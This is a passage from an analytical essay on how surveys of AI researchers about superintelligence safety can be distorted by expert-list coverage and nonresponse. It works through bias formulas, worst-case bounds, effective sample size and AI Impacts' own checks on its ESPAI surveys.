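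Most of the researchers at frontier companies thought steady improvement of existing methods offered a fairly clear path to AI systems that do AI research. Academics were more divided and more sceptical that growth would become explosive, and several saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the frontier company researchers reported regularly discussing the subject at work, while some academics had barely considered it. One said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

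The interviewees offered several explanations. Company researchers said they had personally watched sceptical arguments fail every couple of years. Academics described a culture in which people are rewarded for criticism and remember the field's broken promises. Some participants pointed out that strong believers leave universities for the laboratories, and sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. If company staff are more confident because they have better evidence, a survey that omits them loses information, but if the difference comes from self-selection and money, including them adds bias. Both are probably true to some extent, and a list of names can't show how much each contributes.

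Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate what share of either group holds a given view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found 10 of their 25 participants through contacts and recommendations, and acknowledge that the sample was not random. Opinions varied within each group. One researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. The interviews also don't show which group would be readier to call superintelligence safe. Someone who expects explosive progress may be more frightened by it, or may hope that AI will solve the safety problem too. Still, the study gives a good reason to expect that surveying one group would not reproduce the other's opinions.

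ESPAI suggests a smaller divide. Its respondents in academia and industry both gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction. But "industry" there can mean any company, and everyone on the list had published at a leading venue the year before, so the comparison leaves out laboratory staff who don't publish.

### How a list can decide the result

A small difference between groups can matter when a rule has a threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government will lift its ban if at least 80 percent of AI researchers agree that superintelligence will be developed safely. The survey team invites everyone on a conference list and everyone answers, so the survey has no sampling error or nonresponse. The country also has 3,000 company researchers who don't publish, and their views match those of their colleagues who do.

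| Group | People | Agree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 8,000 | 6,880 | 86% |
| Company researchers who publish | 2,000 | 1,320 | 66% |
| **Everyone on the conference list** | **10,000** | **8,200** | **82%** |
| Company researchers who don't publish | 3,000 | 1,980 | 66% |
| **All researchers** | **13,000** | **10,180** | **78%** |

The conference list passes the test and the full population fails it. If *w* is the share of university researchers on a list, *a* the share of them who agree, and *b* the share of company researchers who agree, then the overall result is

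*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Here *a* is 0.86 and *b* is 0.66, so the result is 80 percent when *w* is 0.70. The conference list has a *w* of 0.80, and adding the missing staff lowers *w* to about 0.62. Adding fewer than half of them would have been enough to bring the result below 80 percent.

The result changes by the shift in *w* multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.185 × 20 points, or 3.7 points. If both groups had the same rate of agreement, the list could omit half the companies in the country without changing the result. If company staff were more confident, the error would be in the opposite direction. With 76 percent agreement in universities and 90 percent in companies, the survey would fail with 79 percent on the conference list but pass with 81 percent in the full population.

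A company could therefore affect the outcome through its publication policy. It could raise its staff's share of the list by putting more of them on conference papers, or remove them from it by forbidding publication, regardless of what anyone thought about safety.

### Two venues or six

After AI Impacts expanded ESPAI from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues checked whether the newly included researchers gave different forecasts. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at one of the two original conferences and 1,375 only at the added venues. The team compared the years by which each group's forecasts gave various milestones a 50% chance of being feasible.

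The two groups' forecasts differed by less than seven months for 35 of the 38 milestones, and by three months for machines outperforming humans at every task. The largest gap, about six years, was on the automation of all human jobs, which respondents as a whole put 93 years away. Adding venues evidently changed the forecasts little, so it is unlikely to explain why the predicted dates became so much earlier between 2022 and 2023.

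That is reassuring for a team deciding how many conferences to include. It helps less in choosing between rival kinds of expert, because all six venues are selective academic outlets and many people publish at both the old and the new ones. The published comparison also covers dates, whereas a certifying survey would be about safety, and two groups that agree on when a machine will arrive can still disagree completely about whether anyone will control it.

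### Choosing a panel

An alternative is to define the experts first and then go and find them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, does this for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed a fixed group repeatedly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how they sought out the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They recruited from four communities:

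- computer scientists, through citation counts and the top-rated papers at leading conferences
- economists, including highly cited authors on AI and members of an existing expert panel
- industry staff, through contributions to advanced models or employment at well-funded AI companies
- policy researchers, through the institutions that lead the debate on AI

The researchers added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

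The panel's main advantage is that it can include engineers because of where they work, even if they haven't published recently. Of its 76 industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Members also spent longer on each survey, a median of 44 minutes compared with 16 for ESPAI. A panel can also show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale, 15 percent of them moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down. Because the same people answered both times, a difference in who was sampled can't explain the change.

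The drawback is that the organisers' judgement replaces a rule. Murphy and colleagues largely invited everyone who met their criteria, and drew names at random only from some of the larger sources. When too few people enrolled, they widened the list from 1,773 names to 4,013. Recommendations added another 172 invitees, who may well share the views of whoever recommended them. The team then in effect set *w* by hand, giving each of the four communities equal weight, so economists and policy researchers together account for half of the expert result. That is defensible for a project meant to gather a range of perspectives, but a government that used the result to certify safety would have to explain why an economist's opinion should count for as much as an engineer's.

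Critics could also object to particular members. The policy group draws heavily on organisations including the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement. The industry group includes employees of companies that hope to build superintelligence. Even when laboratory staff are invited, they may not respond. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of respondents.

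LEAP offers some evidence that the choice of experts matters less than one might fear. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four communities, and few were statistically significant. This is in tension with the divide that Field and colleagues describe. But the LEAP questions were about the progress and use of AI, and most of the industry members did not work at the five companies named above. The groups were also small. A survey with 76 people in each of two groups would usually fail to detect a ten-point difference in the share who agree, which would be enough to decide a vote near a threshold.

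### Signatures without a denominator

Laboratory staff can also state their views without a survey. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By one count on its website, it has 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. Conference lists are most likely to miss these people, so the letter might seem to supply the missing data.

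As with the Statement on Superintelligence, though, nobody can calculate what share of eligible people signed without knowing how many could have signed. The letter calls its signatories "employees of frontier AI companies", but they include staff of smaller firms such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. It is unclear whether the total should include lawyers and sales staff, or all of Google. The number of signatures was also changing. The letter had 1,134 on 28 July, and two days later Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200.

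The signatures are also spread very unevenly across companies. A plain-text copy of the list from 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic employees supplied nearly half of them, although Google is a far larger company. Those 533 people would be a majority of the eligible Anthropic employees who saw the letter if there were 1,000 of them, but about one in nine if there were 5,000.

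Differences in opinion are only one possible reason for the pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Signing is easier when an employer approves, and some people may sign partly to please their employer. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so many apparently saw some risk in signing publicly.

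The people who signed the letter did not all mean the same thing by it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that their published comments conflict. The letter is still good evidence that more than a thousand people inside the industry want governments to be able to slow the industry down, which policymakers could not have learned from a list of conference authors.

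## How far could those who did not answer change the result?

A list of exactly the right people is of limited use if most of them ignore the invitation. The resulting distortion depends on the opinions of those who did not answer, which the survey team doesn't know, but a few short formulas show how large it could be. These formulas cover only the people invited, so any coverage error is additional.

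### Two formulas for the same error

Let *r* be the response rate. The true share of invited people who hold some view is an average of the share among respondents and the share among nonrespondents, weighted by the size of each group:

true share = *r* × (respondents' share) + (1 − *r*) × (nonrespondents' share).

The team reports the respondents' share. Subtracting the true share from it gives the nonresponse bias:

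bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' share − nonrespondents' share).

In the imaginary country with 1,000 researchers, 80 percent of those who answered the safety question agreed, compared with 152 of the 340 who didn't answer, or 44.7 percent. The bias is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups, 0.85 × 35.3, or about 30 percentage points.

This formula makes it look as if a higher response rate must shrink the bias, because 1 − *r* gets smaller. But that only follows if the gap between the two groups stays the same, and it often doesn't. A second version, which the statistician Jelke Bethlehem published in 1988, makes this easier to see. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, use it in their study of European surveys. It starts from each person's response propensity, the probability that they answer if invited:

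bias = (covariance of propensity and opinion) / (average propensity).

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the quantities are people's opinions and their propensity to answer, and the covariance is zero if the two are unrelated. For a yes-or-no opinion that a share *P* of people hold, it equals *P*(1 − *P*) times the difference in average propensity between those who hold the opinion and those who don't.

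Suppose a team invites 10,000 researchers, and half of them think superintelligence will be developed safely. Those who think so have a 20 percent chance of answering, and the rest have a 10 percent chance. The team can expect 1,000 answers from the first group and 500 from the second, which would give a response rate of 15 percent and agreement of 67 percent, about 17 points too high. The covariance between agreeing and the chance of answering is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.025. Dividing it by the average chance of answering, 0.15, gives the same bias of 0.167.

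Now suppose that money and reminders double everyone's propensity to respond. The team gets 2,000 answers from one side and 1,000 from the other. Its response rate is a respectable 30 percent, but it still reports 67 percent agreement. In the first formula, 1 − *r* has fallen from 0.85 to 0.70, but the gap between respondents and nonrespondents has widened from 20 points to 24, so the bias is unchanged. The extra spending has reduced only the sampling error. To reduce the bias, the team would have to raise the reluctant side's response rate by a larger factor than the willing side's.

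### What the answers guarantee

A team can't use either formula on its own survey, because both need the opinions of people who never replied. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on a way around this, which is to work out what the data imply if nobody assumes anything about the missing people. Whatever they think, the share of them who agree can't be below 0 or above 1. If *p* is the share among respondents, putting those two extremes into the weighted average gives

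*rp* ≤ true share ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*).

These are the worst-case bounds. They are always 1 − *r* apart, whatever the respondents said and however many there were.

The idea predates Manski's work. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, point out that three statisticians used the same bounds in 1954 to examine the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, and that later literature didn't pursue the approach. Their own example is a long-running US survey of young people. The survey had set out to interview a random sample of 6,812 people, and in 1991 it had employment data for 5,556 of them, a response rate of nearly 82 percent, which is far higher than any in AI research. Of those 5,556 people, 78 percent had jobs, but the bounds on the true employment rate still run from 64 to 82 percent. Sampling error adds only about a point of uncertainty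 at each end, which is why Horowitz and Manski treat it as a secondary concern unless the sample is very small or nearly everyone answers.

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The response rate *r* was 0.15. If no nonrespondent would have given such an answer, the share among all invited researchers would be between 0.15 × 0.38 and 0.15 × 0.51, or about 6 to 8 percent, which is the lower bound. If every nonrespondent would have, the share would be 91 to 93 percent, which is the upper bound.

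The lower figure, 38 percent, is close to a simple head count, because 2,704 people answered that question and about 1,000 of them gave that answer. The team put the question behind the 51 percent to a random subset, so its floor of 8 percent depends on that subset being typical of the respondents. Counting the authors whom the team couldn't reach by email as nonrespondents lowers the floors to about 5 and 6.5 percent.

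That is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researchers, or only a handful, are worried, but 6 percent is still a small minority, as a critic could correctly point out.

The same calculation weakens a claim of near-agreement much more. At the same 15 percent response rate, if 95 percent of respondents said that superintelligence would be developed safely, the floor would be 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14 percent. If every respondent said so, it would be 15 percent. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents, a survey cannot establish even a bare majority among the people invited unless more than half of them reply.

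| Respondents who hold the view | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 6% | 91% |
| 51% | 8% | 93% |
| 95% | 14% | 99% |
| 100% | 15% | 100% |

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, want pollsters to publish this uncertainty. They propose a "total margin of error" that covers nonresponse as well as sampling. A pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents would report the midpoint of the bounds instead of the respondents' share, with a total margin of

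½ × √(*r*²/*n* + (1 − *r*)²),

where *n* is the number of answers. The first term under the root is for sampling and the second for nonresponse. With 2,778 answers and a response rate of 15 percent, the first is so small that it doesn't affect the result to three decimal places. A survey in which 95 percent agreed would report 57 percent, plus or minus 42.5 points.

Dominitz and Manski's main illustration is a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, interviewed 1,532, and published a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. The formula above gives about 49 points. (The two aren't quite on the same scale, because the published margin is a 95 percent interval and the other is a typical error in the worst case, but this hardly matters with numbers so far apart.)

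The bounds separate what the answers prove from what someone has to assume. They don't forecast the error, so they can be far wider than the errors usually seen in election polls, which come nowhere near 49 points. Pollsters know how large those errors are because elections reveal them, but nobody will ever count the true opinions of AI researchers. Horowitz and Manski argue that such bounds give researchers with very different beliefs about the missing people a set of conclusions they can all accept. People who disagree about superintelligence will hold very different beliefs about who stays silent, but they would all have to agree on the 6 percent, and on very little else.

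### Medians

Nonresponse could change the ESPAI median, a 5 percent chance of extinction, more than it could change the shares. A median is the middle answer, with half of the answers below it and half above, and 85 percent of the people invited did not answer. The median for everyone invited would be zero if those people would all have answered zero, and 100 percent if they would all have answered 100 percent.

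With a higher response rate, the median does have useful bounds. *Bounds on Quantiles in the Presence of Full and Partial Item Nonresponse* extends Manski's approach to cases of this kind. Put the respondents' answers in order from lowest to highest. The median for everyone invited must then lie between the answers found at fractions

1 − 1/(2*r*) and 1/(2*r*)

of the way along. At a response rate of 80 percent, these are the answers 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the way up, which may be close together. At 60 percent, they are 17 and 83 percent of the way up. At 50 percent they are the lowest and highest answers that anyone gave, and below that the fractions fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the respondents' answers set no limit at all.

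An average is a little more informative, because every answer contributes to it. Respondents in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9 percent. If everyone else invited had answered zero, the average would have been 0.15 × 9, or about 1.4 percent. Many people would still consider that a high chance of human extinction.

### When one side answers more readily

The worst case requires everyone who did not answer to hold the same view, which is hard to believe of several thousand researchers. A more realistic worry is that people on both sides answer, but those on one side are more likely to respond.

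Suppose people who hold a view are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. The odds among the respondents, meaning the number who hold the view for each one who doesn't, are then *k* times the true odds. To get back to the truth, divide by *k*. In terms of shares,

true share = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

Grace and colleagues report a range for the share of respondents worried about extinction, and 45 percent is near the middle of it. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as others, the true share would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 2 × 0.55), or about 29 percent. If they were half as likely, it would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55), or about 62 percent. The same answers are therefore compatible with either a minority or a majority of researchers being worried.

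Suppose 90 percent of respondents agree that development will be safe, which is odds of nine to one. If experts who agree are twice as likely to respond as those who disagree, the true odds are four and a half to one, and the true share who agree is about 82 percent.

| Share among respondents | True share if they answer half as often as others | Twice as often | Three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
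| 45% | 62% | 29% | 21% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% | 57% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% | 75% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% | 86% |

A claim of consensus depends on the share of experts who dissent. In the 90 percent case, that share rises from 10 percent to 18 if dissenters are half as likely to answer as those who agree, so the survey understates dissent by nearly half. The error is this large even though high shares of agreement move by fewer points than middling ones.

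If experts who agree are twice as likely to answer as those who don't agree, an overall response rate of 15 percent means that 16.5 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second answer. Both rates are low, so nobody reading the survey would notice the difference. Differences of this size do occur between groups of AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts from outside the top AI laboratories were about two and a half times as likely to respond as those laboratories' staff. This doesn't show whether response rates differ as much between experts with different opinions about safety.

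Very large differences in response rates are less plausible. If the experts invited were evenly split, 90 percent agreement among respondents would require those who agree to answer nine times as often as the rest, for example at rates of 27 percent and 3 percent. That could happen if one side organised a boycott, but it would be surprising in an ordinary survey with a neutral invitation.

Dominitz and Manski also consider pollsters who are willing to make a limited assumption about the nonrespondents. If the share of nonrespondents who agree lies between *a* and *b*, the true share lies between *rp* + (1 − *r*)*a* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)*b*. Suppose 90 percent of respondents agree, and a government assumes that the share among nonrespondents is at most 20 points lower. The lower bound is then 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.70, or 73 percent. That is far more useful than the 13.5 percent guaranteed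 without the assumption, but the government would need a good reason to believe the assumption.

Nonresponse can also distort changes over time. The share of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. Researchers may have become less worried, but the survey would have shown the same fall without anyone changing their mind if worried people had been one and a half times as likely as others to answer in 2022 and equally likely in 2023. ChatGPT and two much-publicised open letters on AI safety came out between the two rounds, and they probably affected who chose to take a survey about AI. They could just as well have made worried people more likely to answer relative to others, in which case the real fall was larger.

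### How many random answers is a survey worth?

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, by the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), provides a way to measure how informative nearly 3,000 answers are. It assigns every person in the population two numbers, one for their opinion and one that is 1 if the data include their answer and 0 if not. The correlation between these numbers is the *data defect correlation*, ρ. It is near zero if answering has nothing to do with opinion, positive if people who hold the view being measured are overrepresented, and negative if they are underrepresented.

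The error of the survey is then exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where *f* is the share of the population whose answers the team has, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 when a yes-or-no question splits people evenly. Meng calls the three terms data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The formula is the covariance version from above in another form, and it holds for any dataset however the team collected it, provided that people's recorded answers are their true ones.

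If the population is the people invited, *f* is the response rate. When *f* is 0.15, the middle term is 2.38. If ρ is 0.05 and opinion is evenly split, the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5, or about 6 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 is very weak by the usual standards of social science. Here it means that 16.8 percent of the people on one side answer and 13.2 percent of those on the other.

Meng then asks how large a perfect random sample, in which everybody answers, would have to be to have the same typical error. This is the *effective sample size*, and it is at most

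*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1/ρ².

At a response rate of 15 percent and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 0.176 × 400, or about 70. The formula doesn't include the number of answers, so 150,000 answers from a million people give no more information about the average than 2,778 from 18,459. In both cases, a random sample of 70 people who all replied would be just as informative. In the example where 45 percent of respondents are worried and worried people answer twice as often, the correlation is about 0.15 and the effective sample size is 8.

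Applied to the surveys of AI researchers, the formula turns their usual ranking upside down:

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21.5% | 110 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 19.8% | 99 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | 82 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 71 |
| University College London, 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% | 18 |

This is a reason not to be impressed by the second column, but the last column isn't a fair ranking either. It assumes the same correlation in every survey, and nobody knows the correlation in any of them. Suppose instead that one side was 1.27 times as likely to answer in every survey, as in the example with 16.8 and 13.2 percent. The bias would then be 6 points in all five, and each would be worth about 70 random answers. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether low response rates go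 with larger bias.

Large samples also make a biased result look more certain. Meng shows that the error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ × √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the size of the population and ρ is the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer would be. For the 18,459 researchers whom the ESPAI team reached in 2023, a ρ of 0.05 would put the result nearly seven standard errors from the truth, while the usual 95 percent interval extends less than two on either side. Grace and colleagues are careful to attribute the narrower interval around their 2023 forecast to greater confidence about the average *respondent's* views.

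A team can't estimate ρ from its own answers, because they come only from people who responded. It needs an outside record of the truth. Meng had one for the 2016 US presidential election and compared it with a large academic survey of voters. For support for Donald Trump, ρ was about −0.005, so his supporters were very slightly underrepresented. At that level, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

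An estimate from those 2.3 million answers would be off by about 2.5 points if opinion were evenly split. With answers from only 1 percent of voters, the worst-case bounds would allow an error of 50 points. So the error from real nonresponse can be much smaller than the worst case, even when almost nobody's answer is in the data. Nonresponse bias can also persist after everyone knows about it. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same pattern in the 2024 election. The poll's errors were within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but its errors for Trump exceeded ten standard deviations in California and Texas, which had the largest samples.

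### A quarter of a million answers a week

The best-known demonstration of this comes from surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in *Nature* that year by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared the survey estimates with the CDC's count.

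The largest survey, by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, recruited people through their Facebook feeds and collected about 250,000 answers a week. By mid-May its estimate was 17 points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 answers per round and was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with only about 1,000 answers per round, was 4 points off in mid-May, and its 95 percent intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Delphi–Facebook survey had intervals too narrow to see on a graph. Bradley and colleagues calculate that its roughly 250,000 weekly answers in April were worth fewer than 10 from a random sample.

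The Census Bureau's failure is more instructive for surveys of AI researchers. The Bureau drew households at random from an excellent address list, limited to the roughly 81 percent with a known phone number or email address, much as a careful team would sample from a list of conference authors. Random selection did not protect it from the combined effect of missing contact details and nonresponse.

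Smaller surveys can be wrong too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other online surveys of small to medium size, and two missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with vaccination records for adults under 60. The errors range from 11 points too low to 18 points too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points. Most of the surveys with a statistically significant error overstated vaccination, but five understated it.

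Members of the team behind the Facebook survey defended it in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they built it to detect sudden changes and local differences quickly, such as a rise in symptoms in one county. They argue that for such purposes its effective sample size is thousands or tens of thousands of answers a week. They also object that Meng's framework leaves out errors unrelated to who answers, such as people misreporting their vaccinations. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of ρ includes such errors, so missing people may not account for all of the 17 points.

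The defence is reasonable for a survey meant to follow trends, although Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. It wouldn't help a survey meant to certify safety, because a government would want to know what share of researchers think development will be safe. A survey that was consistently 15 points too high would be useless for that, even if it tracked yearly changes accurately.

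### Do low response rates go with large errors?

Nonresponse can change a result in these ways, but the most cited evidence on how often it does so is more comforting. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) pooled 59 studies designed to measure the bias directly and found that response rates were a poor guide to it. Some surveys with low response rates were accurate, and some with high rates were not.

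The covariance formula implies that nonresponse adds little bias when its causes have little to do with opinions. A researcher who misses the survey email because of a conference deadline, for example, does not necessarily bias the result. The formula applies to each question separately, so the same respondents might yield an accurate estimate of how many researchers work in industry but a badly distorted estimate of how many fear extinction.

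Later work is divided. Jabkowski and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 69 papers which found that higher response rates go with less bias. Their own study of 776 European surveys of the general public from 1999 to 2020 found no rise in bias as response rates fell. However, they measured bias by comparing the balance of men and women in each survey with the balance expected from marital status and household size. This check works almost anywhere, but a survey that passes it could still include too many or too few people who distrust AI companies.

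The findings of Groves and Peytcheva imply that a low response rate alone does not show that a survey is biased. Critics who dismiss ESPAI because only 15 percent answered still need some evidence that those who answered think differently from those who did not. A survey team also should not pursue a higher response rate for its own sake. If the people who are easiest to add resemble those who have already replied, the team may spend its whole budget without reducing the bias.

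Bias can be large even if response rates predict it poorly. If they do, a team can't tell from its response rate whether its bias is large or small, although the worst case becomes less bad as *r* rises. It has to find out by other means. Groves and Peytcheva could draw conclusions about bias only because the 59 studies had some information about the people who didn't answer. ESPAI's organisers know where their nonrespondents published, but not what they think about extinction.

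The excuse is also weakest when the topic affects who answers. People don't usually decide whether to take part in a general household survey because of their views on one item in it. But researchers invited to a survey on whether superintelligence will be safe would already know that the result could end a ban. Some would answer because they wanted the ban lifted or kept, and others might refuse because they considered the exercise illegitimate, so their willingness to answer would be correlated with the opinion the team was trying to measure.

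## Do worried or dismissive researchers answer more often?

Critics of AI Impacts' surveys usually suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer them. Someone who fears for humanity's future has an obvious reason to spend 16 minutes on a questionnaire about AI, and someone who thinks talk of extinction is hype may not want to contribute to it. Either tendency would make the field look more worried than it is. But the surveys could also attract optimists who enjoy describing the future they are building, or sceptics who want to dispute the risk, and then the results would understate how worried the field is.

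AI Impacts has not published the opinions of a random sample of its nonrespondents, so the evidence is indirect. Its team has checked for nonresponse bias in several ways, but each check could have revealed only some kinds of bias.

### When a topic affects who answers

In 2000 the survey researchers Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed *leverage-saliency theory* to explain why people accept or refuse survey requests. The leverage of a feature, such as the survey's topic, sponsor, length or payment, is how strongly it attracts or repels a particular person. Its saliency is how prominent the request makes it. A feature with strong leverage has little effect if nobody notices it. The subject of human extinction might attract a safety researcher and repel a colleague who considers it hype, but it can't influence either of them if they don't know it will come up.

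Groves, Singer and Corning tested the idea on people whose level of community involvement they already knew. Involved people were more willing to fill in a questionnaire, but a payment narrowed the gap by giving everyone else a reason to take part. In 2004 Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko tested the effect of the topic by asking samples of teachers, new parents, political donors and other groups to take surveys on different subjects. People had about 40 percent higher odds of cooperating when the subject was likely to interest them.

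If interest had the same effect in a survey of AI researchers with a response rate near 15 percent, about 17 percent of interested people and 13 percent of the rest would answer, making interested people about 1.3 times as likely to respond. Of ESPAI's 2023 respondents, 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If the interested people were exactly those with this level of worry, they would make up about 32 percent of everyone invited.

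But interest and worry overlap only partly. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely good outcomes a median chance of 15 percent, compared with 10 percent among those who had thought less. Both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5 percent. On a question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was 9 percent among those who had thought more and 5 percent among those who had thought little. A survey with too many interested respondents would therefore probably overstate both the field's hopes and its fears.

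### What the invitation gave away

AI Impacts' methods fit the theory well. The 2023 invitation displayed the payment prominently and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It named the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts, and it linked to earlier rounds of the survey. According to AI Impacts, even the linked pages did not put extinction first. The abstract of the 2016 paper was entirely about when AI would reach various abilities, and the web page on the 2022 results mentioned extinction only some way down. A recipient who had never heard of the survey would have had little reason to expect questions about human extinction.

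Many recipients had probably heard of the survey. The 2016 edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people were increasingly likely to recognise the survey. Katja Grace doubts that this mattered much, because respondents in 2016, when hardly anyone knew of AI Impacts, also gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5 percent. This is reasonable evidence, since a bias caused by fame should have grown as the survey became famous. It isn't conclusive, because the field's real opinions may have changed in the seven years after 2016 and hidden the effect.

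The vague wording is a precaution, and nobody has measured how well it works. The team could have tested it by sending a random half of the list an invitation that mentioned risk, then comparing response rates and answers. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Vael Gates, who as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford invited authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to interviews. That invitation mentioned the "benefits and risks of AI", and Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5 percent replied. The word "risks" may not explain the low response, because an interview is a bigger commitment than a questionnaire and Gates didn't test other wordings. Gates's impression was that the people who accepted tended to be friendly and sociable, to want the money or a chance to talk about their work, and to have time, none of which has much to do with opinions on extinction.

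#### The logo test

Grace tried several logos in 2022, and each drew responses from 8 or 9 percent of people. One was the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose warnings about extinction might have attracted worried researchers. Other versions carried the logos of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute or AI Impacts, or no logo. Response rates varied more with the affiliations listed, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, which looks like chance.

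Grace concludes that she would have noticed if MIRI's logo had notably encouraged people to take part, but she says that this "was not a careful scientific experiment". She sent the invitations in tiny batches, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and favoured whichever versions seemed to be working.

Even a careful version of this test would have missed the most serious possibility, which is that a logo changes who answers without changing how many do. Suppose half of the researchers are worried, and 8.5 percent of all researchers answer an invitation with no logo. MIRI's logo might raise the rate to 12 percent among the worried and lower it to 5 percent among the others. The overall rate would still be 8.5 percent, but worried people would supply 71 percent of the answers instead of half. To detect this, the team would have to compare what people said under each logo, but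 AI Impacts reports only how many responded.

### People who looked and left

Some researchers learn what the survey is about only after opening it. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it and 492 of them (15 percent) answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. Grace infers that many of them left before reaching that page, so there was little scope for bias.

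The effect could be larger than that suggests. If all 492 who left would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10 percent chance, the worried share among people who opened the survey would fall from 38 to 32 percent, and the median would fall to just below 5 percent. If all 492 were worried, the share would rise to 48 percent. Both assumptions are extreme, since people also leave for reasons unrelated to their views, such as opening the email on a phone and forgetting about it, but AI Impacts has no data on why these people left.

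In 2023, 95 percent of the people who started the survey reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. 90 percent answered even the most skipped question, which was about the automation of AI researchers' own jobs. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5 percent even if the least worried 5 percent had dropped out and the least worried 5 percent of the remainder had skipped the later extinction question. Item nonresponse is therefore not a concern for the 2023 median.

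Grace also argues that if many researchers refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This argument is weaker, because people who start a survey have already shown some goodwill, and the $50 on offer gives them a reason to put up with a question they find silly. Someone who refuses on principle after reading about the survey in the news would never be among the dropouts.

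The reassurance also doesn't apply to 2022, when only 73 percent finished the survey. Of the 738 respondents that year, 559 answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, and 48 percent of them gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If the other 179 had all answered and given a chance below 10 percent, the share would have been 36 percent. Missing answers could therefore account for the entire apparent fall in worry, from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in the next survey.

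### How interested were the respondents?

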